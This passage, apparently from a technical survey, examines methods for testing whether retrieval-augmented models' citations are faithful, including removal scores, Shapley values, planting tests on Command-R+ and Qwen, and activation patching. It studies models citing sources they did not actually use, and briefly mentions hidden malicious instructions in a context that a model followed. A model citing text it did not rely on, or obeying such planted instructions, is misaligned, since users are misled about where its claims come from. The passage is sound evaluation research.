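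Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.98 with the full context, 0.10 without the cited sentences and 0.95 with only the cited sentences. Necessity is 2.28, sufficiency is −0.03, and the sum is 2.25. A sufficiency near zero is good because the statement is about as probable with the cited text alone as with the full context. A strongly negative value suggests that the citation is incomplete. For example, the cited sentence might give only a bridge's cost when the statement also gives its building time.

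A model that learned a fact in training can produce it with almost any text in the prompt, including an irrelevant citation. The sufficiency score will then be close to zero, which counts as good even though the answer didn't depend on the citation. A good sufficiency score therefore means little unless necessity is also high.

Chuang and colleagues used the sum to choose among up to ten candidate citations for each statement, and also as a training signal. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two articles, citation F1 (a combination of precision and recall) was 64.1 before selection. It rose to 66.6 with necessity alone, 67.0 with sufficiency alone and 68.8 with both. GPT-4o graded the citations for support, so the gain shows that removal scores help find supporting text, but not whether the selected citations are faithful.

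### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages 1 and 3 both say that the bridge opened in 1931, and the other three passages don't mention the date. The invented probabilities below show the effect of removing passage 1, passage 3 or both. They are plain probabilities rather than logarithms, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Passages with the date still in the context | Probability of "1931" |
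|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.98 |
| Only 1 | 0.96 |
| Only 3 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.88. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out scores would think neither passage mattered. *MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a method for crediting the sources of generated search answers, criticizes leave-one-out for this reason.

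The Shapley value, which CC-SHAP applies to tokens, corrects the undercount by averaging each passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. If passage 1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.96, a gain of 0.86. If it comes after passage 3, it adds only 0.02. Its average is 0.44. Passage 3 also averages 0.44, and together they account for the full gain of 0.88. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses the same average to measure how much each retrieved document contributes to each token of an answer.

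*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: the shares add up to the total, a document that never adds anything gets zero, and documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares. The last property is also a limitation for judging citations, because a Shapley value shows that a passage could contribute, but not that the model used it in the original run. The model may have copied the date from passage 1 and taken nothing from passage 3, but each passage still gets half because either could have supplied the date.

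Exact Shapley values also require a result for every combination of passages, or 32 for five passages and 1,024 for ten. Sampling reduces the number, but each sampled combination takes another run.

ContextCite's random removals often delete both copies of a fact, so it is less vulnerable to redundancy than leave-one-out. In the bridge example, a linear fit to all four combinations would also give each passage half the effect. But the share it gives each passage shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If five passages each state the date and any one is enough, the Shapley value gives each a fifth of the total effect, an ordinary linear fit gives each a sixteenth, and leave-one-out gives each zero.

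SelfCite's scores depend on how many of the copies the model cites. If the model cites only passage 1, necessity is close to zero because passage 3 remains. If it cites both, removing them together lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.10, and necessity rises to 2.28, even though the citation to passage 1 is the same.

Redundancy matters less when the evaluator only wants to rank the passages, because even a drop of 0.02 is more than an irrelevant passage would produce. Liu and colleagues tested this on contexts padded with redundant passages, measuring how much of a designed set of answers the top-ranked passages covered. Leave-one-out covered 79.2%, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking, while ContextCite covered 10.5 points more than random. So leave-one-out can rank passages usefully even when its scores are too small to show how much each passage matters.

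Jain and Vedam measured the problem on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the system had retrieved at least two of the passages marked as evidence. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one (F1, on a scale of 0 to 1). Removing one evidence passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493. For seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions was about a book series, which the model could identify from either the *Animorphs* article or the article on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. With both removed, it named a different series.

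Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, but they are substitutes, since one can stand in for another. The 13.7% figure is probably low for ordinary retrieval, because HotpotQA's questions are designed so that each article supplies a different piece of the answer. A web search for a well-known date, by contrast, may return five pages that all state it.

### Does the answer have to change?

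A citation can be faithful even if removing the cited passage leaves the answer unchanged. A model may have taken a date from passage 1 but, without that passage, still find it in passage 3 or recall it from training. Only the counterfactual reading of influence requires the answer to change, so it wrongly treats the citation as unfaithful when the model has such a backup.

A qualified version of the condition is correct. If a passage influenced the claim, and nothing else available to the model could have supplied it, then removing the passage must make the claim less likely. But this version can't justify rejecting a citation from the removal result alone, because if the model still makes the claim, something else could evidently supply it, and the condition doesn't apply.

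An evaluator can learn more by also removing every passage that states the claim:

| Only the cited passage removed | Every passage with the claim removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The claim depended on the cited passage |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | Another passage could replace the cited one, and it is unclear which the model used |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The model could recall the claim or infer it from the remaining text |

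In the last case, running the model without any passages helps separate recall from inference. If the model can recall the claim, value substitution is the better test.

If the answer changes when a passage is removed, that is fairly good evidence that the passage had some effect. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the passage had none, because the answer could stay the same for several other reasons. The evaluator should still remove a few irrelevant passages as a control, to see how much the answer changes when no evidence is lost.

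### Removal compared with replacement and duplication

Jain and Vedam compared removing a passage, replacing it with an unhelpful one, and adding a second copy. The table gives the share of correct answers. 2WikiMultihopQA, like HotpotQA, has questions that require combining several passages.

| Model and questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 from HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
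| Qwen-3 8B, 100 from 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 100 from HotpotQA | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Replacing passages hurt the answers about as much as removing them, even though replacement keeps the number of passages the same. This suggests the answers got worse because information was missing, not because the prompt was shorter. The kind of replacement made little difference. On about 99 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3 8B got 35.4% right whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the passage it replaced. In a separate run, the model got 22% right with no passages and 58% with retrieval.

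The software favored removing passages that the model's output listed as used and that HotpotQA listed as evidence, since these are the most likely to deserve a citation. Even so, as many as 70% of GPT-5.2's correct answers may have stayed the same after the removal. An evaluator who treated every unchanged answer as a sign of an unfaithful citation would reject many citations that could well be faithful.

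The same rule inflates Jain and Vedam's measure of changed behavior, D, because half of D depends on which passages the model lists as used. If the model listed only the removed passage, D is at least 0.5 even if the answer stays the same. The averages of 0.53 to 0.63 after removal are therefore weaker evidence of changed behavior than they seem. Duplication doesn't have this problem, and D averaged only 0.06 to 0.08 when passages were duplicated.

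### Can a model name the passage that mattered most?

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether a model can identify which passage its answer depends on. The test used GroupQA, which has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and an average of 9.2 web passages per question. For 200 of these questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the passage whose removal would most change its decision. Naphade then removed each passage in turn to find the one whose removal most changed the model's probability of answering "yes".

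The model named the right passage on 26% of the questions (about 52). Guessing among about nine passages would have been right about 11% of the time (about 22 questions). The model did better than chance, but Naphade reasonably concludes that its own account is not a reliable guide to what its answers depend on.

The result is less informative about citations. A citation identifies a source for a claim, whereas this task asked the model to predict the outcome of an experiment on itself. Several passages in each set also supported the same answer, so removing one that the model had relied on could have left the answer unchanged.

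The "most influential" passage may also often have had only slightly more effect than the others. Naphade reports that giving Llama-3.1-70B all the passages moved its probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.0074, and removing a single passage may have had a similarly small effect. But the effects of opposing passages could have canceled out, and the paper also reports that the model's answers flipped on 12.1% of questions, so some passages probably had larger effects.

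### Crossing citation with influence

*ProvenAI* sorts each retrieved passage by whether the model cited it and whether removing it had much effect:

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

This is a useful way to organize the results because it also reveals uncited passages that affected the answer. But the label "hallucinated citation" is too strong, because a cited passage can have little measured influence when another passage repeats it, and the citation may still be faithful.

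Faizan and Alharthi had no access to token probabilities, so they generated a new answer after each removal and calculated

φ = 0.8 · Δa + 0.2 · Δc

Δa is the share of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them, and Δc is the same measure for the cited passages. Both range from 0 to 1. Δa can be high for short answers even when the change is trivial. If "Yes" becomes "Yes, both were American", three of the four distinct words are new, so Δa is 0.75.

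Faizan and Alharthi work through one example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Given ten passages, Qwen2.5-3B correctly identified both as American and cited the two passages that HotpotQA lists as evidence. After testing each passage by removing it, the system labeled one cited passage "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It labeled seven of the eight uncited passages "uncited influential" and one "low influence". Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have strengthened the answer.

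The scores suggest another explanation. The average φ across the ten passages was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the supposedly hallucinated citation therefore also changed most of the answer's wording or citations, and removing almost any passage seems to have produced a very different text. The case shows that the model's output was unstable, but it is poor evidence that seven uncited passages supplied information. A control with harmless edits would have helped to distinguish instability from real dependence on a passage.

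The threshold adds to the problem. For each question, the system sets it at the median of the passages' scores, unless the median is below a fixed minimum. At least half of the passages always score at or above the median, so if ten passages all have weak effects above the minimum, the system still labels at least five of them influential. It also labels five passages low when all ten have strong but different effects. In the worked case it flagged eight, which can happen only if several passages tied at the median. A threshold based on control removals would let the number of influential passages vary with the evidence.

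Faizan and Alharthi turned off passage removal when they ran the system on all 7,405 validation questions, because it would have required about eleven runs per question. The worked case therefore gives no estimate of how often cited passages have no influence on the answer.

### Contribution and origin

Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal could distinguish claims that came from memory from claims that came from the context, using the origin labels they had obtained by value substitution. If removal reveals origin, claims from memory should lose less probability when passages disappear. The table gives AUROC for four kinds of removal:

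| Model | Leave-one-out, largest drop | Necessity | Sufficiency | Whole context removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.807 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.640 | 0.603 | 0.684 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.596 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.656 | 0.585 | 0.670 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.665 |

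Leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, better than guessing but too weak to sort individual claims. The 0.5B model's results again rest on only six claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim. It scored 0.507, with an interval of 0.413 to 0.605, so the extra runs did not improve on leave-one-out.

Redundancy probably explains part of the weakness. Removing the whole context, which removes every copy of a fact, raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.70. Measuring the change at the disputed number instead of over the whole sentence raised it further, to 0.79. But this requires knowing which number to check. When the software had to search all the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

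A harder problem is that the model may already remember the answer. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, the AUROC of their best-placed measurement, taken at the disputed number, fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Removing passages mostly shows whether the model needed them, but a claim's origin depends on whether the model used them. When a date is removed rather than altered, nothing competes with the date the model remembers.

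Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they compared was designed to identify origin, so these results don't show that the removal methods work badly for their intended purpose. ContextCite was designed to find the parts of a context that affect an answer, and it does this well when nothing else could have had the same effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

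Leave-one-out can also find useful evidence among passages that look equally relevant. Liu and colleagues built contexts from two passages that contained answers and filler passages on the same question that did not. Leave-one-out distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.876 in contexts of three passages and 0.824 in contexts of 24. With three passages, two standard measures of relevance to the question scored 0.444 and 0.484, no better than guessing. Both measures had scored nearly perfectly when the filler came from unrelated questions, so evaluators should validate removal tests with filler on the same subject.

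Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model writes a statement from what it learned in training, attribution to the context should indicate this by crediting no part of the context. The score of 0.507 is evidence against relying on this, although it comes from one model with only 35 claims from memory, and the labels describe the model's behavior with edited passages. If every passage scores low, the model may have written the claim from memory, or it may have read the claim in a passage but been able to recall it anyway.

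## Adding irrelevant passages to see whether the citation moves

Adding an irrelevant passage tests how the model chooses what to cite, whereas removing a passage mostly tests where a claim came from. All the original evidence stays in the context and the new passage adds nothing relevant, so a model that cites the passage it used should keep citing it.

### What the condition requires

In the bridge example, the model answers "1931" and cites passage 1. The evaluator adds a sixth passage, about penguins, and asks again. If the model still answers "1931", the date can't have come from the penguin passage, which doesn't contain it. Passage 1 is still in the context, so a faithful citation should still point there. This is Wallat and colleagues' irrelevant-passage condition.

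The condition applies only if the answer stays the same. If the model now answers "1929", it has made a different claim, which may have a different source, so there is no point in comparing the two citations. Wallat and colleagues discard such cases. That is right for this condition, but it removes the cases where the added passage had the most effect, so the results cover only the more stable answers.

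Wallat and colleagues admit that the condition also assumes the extra passage doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Suppose passages 1 and 3 both give the date. The model originally takes the date from passage 1 and cites it, but when the penguin passage is added, it takes the date from passage 3 and cites that instead. The citation has moved even though the answer is the same and both citations are faithful.

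It therefore matters where the citation goes:

| Citation after the addition | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Stays on passage 1 | The condition holds |
| Moves to passage 3, which also gives the date | Nothing certain, since the model may have switched sources |
| Moves to passage 2, which doesn't give the date | The new citation is unfaithful, and the model's choice of citations is unstable |
| Goes to the penguin passage | The new citation is unfaithful, and the model cites text that could not have supplied the claim |

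Even if the model cites the penguin passage, that is direct evidence against only the new citation. The original citation of passage 1 may have been faithful. The bad citation is indirect evidence against it, because the same model chose both.

A citation can also move by chance, because many systems give different outputs to identical prompts. Ning and Li (2026) measured this variation in answers in *Same Agent, Different Answers*. They had a RAG system answer 400 questions twice, enlarged the collection it searched, and had it answer the questions twice more. Answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same version of the collection differed 10.9% of the time. Only the remaining 10.25 percentage points reflect the larger collection.

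Ning and Li didn't track citations, but the same subtraction works for them:

excess movement = disagreement between the two contexts − average disagreement within each context

The test needs at least two runs with the original context and two with the extra passage. If the citation differs in 20% of pairs of runs with different contexts and 15% of pairs with the same context, the extra passage accounts for 5 percentage points.

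### How irrelevant passages change answers

Some irrelevant passages are much more likely than others to change the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage p misleads a model on a question q. They gave the model only that passage and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

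DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means the model treats the passage as useless. Amiraz and colleagues called passages below 0.2 weak distractors and those above 0.8 hard distractors. They paired each kind with a passage that contained the answer. With only the answer-bearing passage, seven models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor.

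One question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The good passage connected it with *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the hard distractor, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B answered with that film. The model answered correctly when given a weak distractor about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

Ordinary retrieval tends to return the more distracting kind of irrelevant passage. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down, and that reranking made the top ones even more distracting. A search system ranks a passage highly because it resembles an answer to the question, and that resemblance also misleads the language model.

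The evidence on unrelated passages is mixed. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) reports that large models did better as their contexts held more randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), which reran an earlier experiment on Llama 2 and MPT, found that a single related distractor sharply reduced accuracy, while random passages did no harm in at least one arrangement of the prompt. In *NeoQA* (2025), where the irrelevant texts were news articles, every model did best with none of them. Most of the drop came with the first 20 articles, and adding up to 80 made little further difference.

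Hard distractors are a poor choice for a citation test because they often change the answer, and the condition doesn't cover cases where the answer changes. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can first compute each passage's distracting effect and add only passages with low scores. An evaluator who can't read them can roughly estimate the effect by asking the model the question several times with only the candidate passage.

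### Do models cite plainly irrelevant passages?

Few experiments have added unaltered irrelevant passages and looked at the citations. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) did so with a Mistral model on the ASQA questions. When the context held only passages known to be relevant, citation recall was 65.2% and citation precision was 62.3%. Adding five other passages lowered citation quality however similar they were to the question, but less similar passages lowered it less.

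Those scores average how well the cited passages support the text. They could fall because citations moved to irrelevant passages, or because the model wrote new sentences that nothing supported. They don't show whether the citation for an unchanged claim moved. *What Should I Cite?* (2026) tests the condition less directly, because its models predicted which academic papers a text should cite. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 80% to 90% of their performance at a noise level of 20%.

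The closest test of the condition is a control experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, by Mehedi Khan and Md. Shariful Islam Bhuyan. They replaced one uncited passage out of five with a passage retrieved for a different question, then checked whether the model cited the new passage for a claim it had made before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents trained from it did this in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. The test is incomplete because it replaced a passage instead of adding one and did not count citations that moved among the other four. But it is good evidence that these models almost never cite a passage that has no connection to the claim.

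Adding the penguin passage reveals little because nearly every citation passes that test. The recaller from the earlier bridge example ignores the passage because it looks for one that states the date, and the matcher ignores it because the passage shares no words with the claim. To expose the matcher, the irrelevant passage has to contain some of the claim's words.

### The planting test on Command-R+

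Wallat and colleagues designed such a test for Command-R+, using a 104-billion-parameter version compressed to run on a single graphics processor. They gave it 1,444 real user queries from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Command-R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually about four tokens. It cited three passages per statement on average, so it could easily add another without dropping any.

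The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers the same question from the altered context.
4. If the same statement appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

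They planted the words in three kinds of passage: a random one retrieved for another question, one that the model had predicted to be relevant but never cited, and one that it had cited for a different statement. They added the random passage to the context as a sixth passage. The other two kinds were already in the context, so the altered version replaced the original. Only the random kind therefore involves adding a passage, and because that passage also contains planted words, the test is harder than the one the condition describes.

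For the Apollo Creed question, the random host was an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. After planting, the article broke off partway through a Nixon quotation with the words "that Carl Weathers". The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article along with passages 1 and 2.

| Host passage | Cases | Statement reappeared | Cited the planted passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
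| Random | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 | 55% |

The rates leave out cases where the statement did not reappear. The model cited the planted passage for the same statement in 9%, 39% and 35% of all cases. The test also counts a case whether or not the model kept its original citations. In the Apollo Creed example, the model kept its original citation and added another. Wallat and colleagues don't report how often the model dropped the original passages, which would be more worrying.

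The gap between random and relevant hosts suggests that matching words are not the only influence, because the host's subject wouldn't have mattered if Command-R+ had only matched words. But a relevant host also makes the planted words look more like evidence. If "Carl Weathers" appears at the end of a passage about the character Apollo Creed, a person might take it for a casting credit, and then the passage arguably does support the claim.

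The version published in July 2025 reports the same rates as the December 2024 preprint but adds a check on this problem. For each case in which the model had cited the planted passage, Wallat and colleagues ran the question again with a smaller context and counted how often the statement came back:

| Host passage | Cases | All originally cited passages | One originally cited passage | Planted passage alone |
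|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 35 | 35 | 18 |
| Relevant but uncited | 273 | 111 | 100 | 57 |
| Cited for another statement | 290 | 115 | 93 | 40 |

The planted passage alone was enough in 14% to 21% of cases. Wallat and colleagues had expected almost none, and had expected the originally cited passages to do better. They suggest that the model may have recalled some answers from memory, that the planted words may have acted as hints, and that a few of the planted passages may have contained the claim, though they conclude that most did not.

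That conclusion is probably right, but this check is weak evidence for it. Even the passages the model originally cited brought the statement back in fewer than half the cases, so a failure to bring it back doesn't show that a passage lacks the claim. Among the relevant but uncited hosts, the planted passage brought the statement back about half as often as the original passages did (57 cases against 111). Running each host without the planted words would have shown how many of the 57 were due to those words and how many to memory or the rest of the passage.

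### Why 57% is not a base rate

The experiment's highest rate appears in the abstracts of both versions as the finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The conclusion of the published version is more accurate because it presents 57% as a share of the insertions.

The experiment measured how often Command-R+ cited a passage after researchers had added the model's own words to it. That rate is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary passages seldom end with a copy of the model's answer. Similarly, if 57% of a company's employees click the link in a simulated phishing email, it doesn't follow that 57% of the links they click are phishing links.

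The 57% is also the wrong figure for that purpose because it covers new citations of planted passages. The model's original citations of passages 1 and 2 could all have been faithful.

The figure isn't an upper or lower limit on the base rate either, because the recaller would always pass this test despite its unfaithful citations, and the matcher would often fail it even when its original citation was faithful.

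Later papers have repeated the broader version. Jain and Vedam, like the abstract, report that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and applies the figure to citations in "current attributed RAG systems", although the experiment covered one model and one set of questions. A fair summary would be that when researchers planted Command-R+'s words in a related passage and the model repeated its statement, it cited that passage 57% of the time.

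### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the planting test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses text from the web. In the prompt, they instructed the model to use only the five numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

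Each sentence can have only one citation, so the model can't cite the planted passage without dropping the original citation. This makes the result easier to interpret than it was for Command-R+. Qwen doesn't mark which words a citation covers, so the software planted whichever four consecutive words in the sentence had the most letters.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode called "Christmas with the Joker". The model gave nearly the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context.

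To find out how much of this the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate in a control without planting:

attributable rate = P(cites the host | words planted) − P(cites the host | no words planted)

The control rate depends on the host:

- **Retrieved but uncited passage.** The control is 0. Taking away the planted words restores the original context, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it repeats its original answer. That answer didn't cite the host for this claim, because Khan and Bhuyan chose the host for that reason.
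- **Random passage.** Here the evaluator swaps in a new passage as well as planting words, so only an experiment can give the control rate. This is the 0.2% reported above.
- **Passage cited for another sentence.** If the evaluator asks only whether the model cites the host anywhere in the answer, the control is 100%, because the original answer already cited it.

In the last case, the raw rate is a misleading measure of post-rationalization. After planting, Qwen cited the host somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, but this was 10 to 21 percentage points lower than in the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had planted, the control rate fell to almost 0 and the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

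Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations of the selected statement, so the 100% control doesn't undermine their 55%. But they did not run a control, and they attribute some changes in their answers to the instability of language generation. Some planted passages might therefore have gained a citation even without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results use the retrieved but uncited hosts:

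| Dataset | Followed the plant | Attributable rate (95% interval) | Attributable rate with a random host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1% |

The low rate on RAGTruth could come from its web text or its longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which. Either way, a model's rate on one dataset may not hold on another.

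On Natural Questions, Qwen cited a random passage containing the planted words about as often as Command-R+ did (10.8% against 12%), but it cited a related passage containing them far less often (14.0% against 57%). The citation format may explain part of the gap for related passages, since Command-R+ could add a citation while Qwen had to replace one. But a looser format should have raised the rate for random passages too. The two experiments also differed in the model, the planted words and the cases they counted, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

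Khan and Bhuyan summarize their results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but with QAMPARI included, their counts give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. More importantly, this rate was also measured with planted text, so it shows how easily stray words attract a citation, not how many of Qwen's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

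When the host passage is uncited, their control only confirms that an unchanged context produces an unchanged answer. It can't show whether the claim's words attracted the citation or whether any edit to the passage might have done so. Small edits can disturb citations, since adding four words to a passage that the model had cited for another sentence often made the model stop citing that passage altogether. An evaluator should therefore also plant four words unrelated to the claim and subtract the rate at which they attract the citation.

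Khan and Bhuyan also did not require the answer to stay the same, and kept cases even when the planted words did not reappear in it. They argue that reappearance proves little, because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted. This is true, but Wallat and colleagues had a different reason for requiring the statement to reappear, which was to make sure that both citations belonged to the same claim.

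Khan and Bhuyan instead look for the sentence in the new answer that shares the most words with the original. They accept a match if the shared words make up at least 30% of the distinct words in the two sentences. "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" and "Jack Nicholson plays the Joker" share three of seven distinct words, or 43%, so the two sentences would count as the same claim. Checking that the new sentence gives the same name, date or number would fix this.

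### Matching words or obeying the prompt?

Khan and Bhuyan concede that their results can be read another way. Planting puts the claim's words in the host passage, and the prompt restricts the model to answering from the passages, so citing the host passage could count as following the prompt rather than post-rationalization. They suggest checking a sample of cases by hand to see how often each reading applies, but they have not done so.

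The Joker example shows why this is hard to dismiss. The host's title contains "the Joker", and its text now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a reader could take for an unfinished sentence about the Joker. If the model picked up the name there, the host may also have influenced the answer in that run. Khan and Bhuyan describe passage 4 as a source the model did not use, but their test doesn't establish this because it compares only the model's outputs. Van Dort and Heuss, by contrast, looked inside a model for the matching of words and names behind its citations.

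Obedience explains why the model might accept passage 4 as a source, but not why it would prefer it to passage 1, which states that Ledger played the part. A model that can give only one citation makes a mistake under either interpretation if it chooses a fragment over a clear statement. Obedience is a more plausible explanation for Command-R+, which could cite every passage that seemed to agree and often cited several.

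The host passage's subject matters too. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions items, all five of Qwen's passages came from a single document. When the claim's words are planted in another part of the same article, moving the citation there is more plausible because the article's title and subject already fit the claim. But this can't explain the overall result, since HAGRID had no such questions and gave the highest rate.

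The evaluator can make the obedience reading much harder to defend by planting a complete sentence, rather than a fragment, that uses the claim's words about something else. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, the penguin passage could end with "The town's cinema opened in 1931." This sentence shares words with the claim but gives no date for the bridge. If the model moves its citation from passage 1 to the penguin passage, it has either misread the sentence or matched words, and neither is a good basis for a citation.

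The evaluator can also plant a fragment with a different date, such as "the bridge opened in 1948", in the penguin passage. If the answer changes to 1948, the model treats stray fragments as evidence, and a citation that followed the original fragment may have reflected a real influence on the answer. If the answer stays at 1931, that explanation is less likely, although the conflict between the dates may have made the model ignore the new fragment. The evaluator should also vary the fragment's position. Khan and Bhuyan always put it at the end of the passage, so their rates may partly reflect a tendency to notice whatever comes last.

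## Looking inside the model for the cause of a citation

The tests described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. When a passage states a fact that the model also remembers, they cannot determine whether the model relied on the passage or on its memory. This is why van Dort and Heuss argue that judging faithfulness requires looking at the model's internal computation. They are right about the limits of outputs, but the internal studies published so far have not been able to determine this either.

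### How activation patching works

Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which keeps a long list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which then processes each token separately. Only attention heads can carry a fact from a passage to the answer. Researchers think the MLPs store much of the information learned in training. Each component adds its output to the token's list, so a researcher can change one contribution and see the effect.

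A component's activation is its output in a particular run. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's result moves toward the first's. If it does, the component carries information about the difference.

Van Dort and Heuss took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant passage was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and the irrelevant sentence might be about another country's capital. In the prompt, they told the model to cite the passage only for information it took from there, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

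After the answer, the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a period. The difference between its raw scores (logits) for these two tokens measures its inclination to cite. Van Dort and Heuss normalized the effect of a patch:

score = (patched difference − irrelevant-run difference) / (relevant-run difference − irrelevant-run difference)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant passage and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to −0.5, the score is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25, meaning that head alone restored a quarter of the effect. Copying a component's activation from the irrelevant run into the relevant run shows how much of the tendency to cite is lost.

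### What makes Llama add a citation

Many components mattered. Restoring one attention head typically recovered 10% to 30% of the effect, while corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold at once to produce the citation, so the failure of any one can block it.

The process starts with "Uganda", the name that the passage and the question share. An MLP in the first layer adds information to the model's representation of the name in the passage, and attention carries the result to the name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore the citation or remove it. The activation seems to mark Uganda as something the passage mentions. Components in layers 10 to 20 process this signal, and later components raise the bracket's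 score relative to the period's.

The answer token, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model produced the answer. They conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a shallow heuristic that runs in parallel with answering.

The evidence that the repeated name matters is good, but it doesn't show that the heuristic is shallow. The relevant passage mentions Uganda and the irrelevant one doesn't, so matching the name is enough to tell them apart. A harder test would use a passage such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which mentions the country but not its capital. If the model cited that passage for "Kampala", the evidence that the heuristic is shallow would be much stronger.

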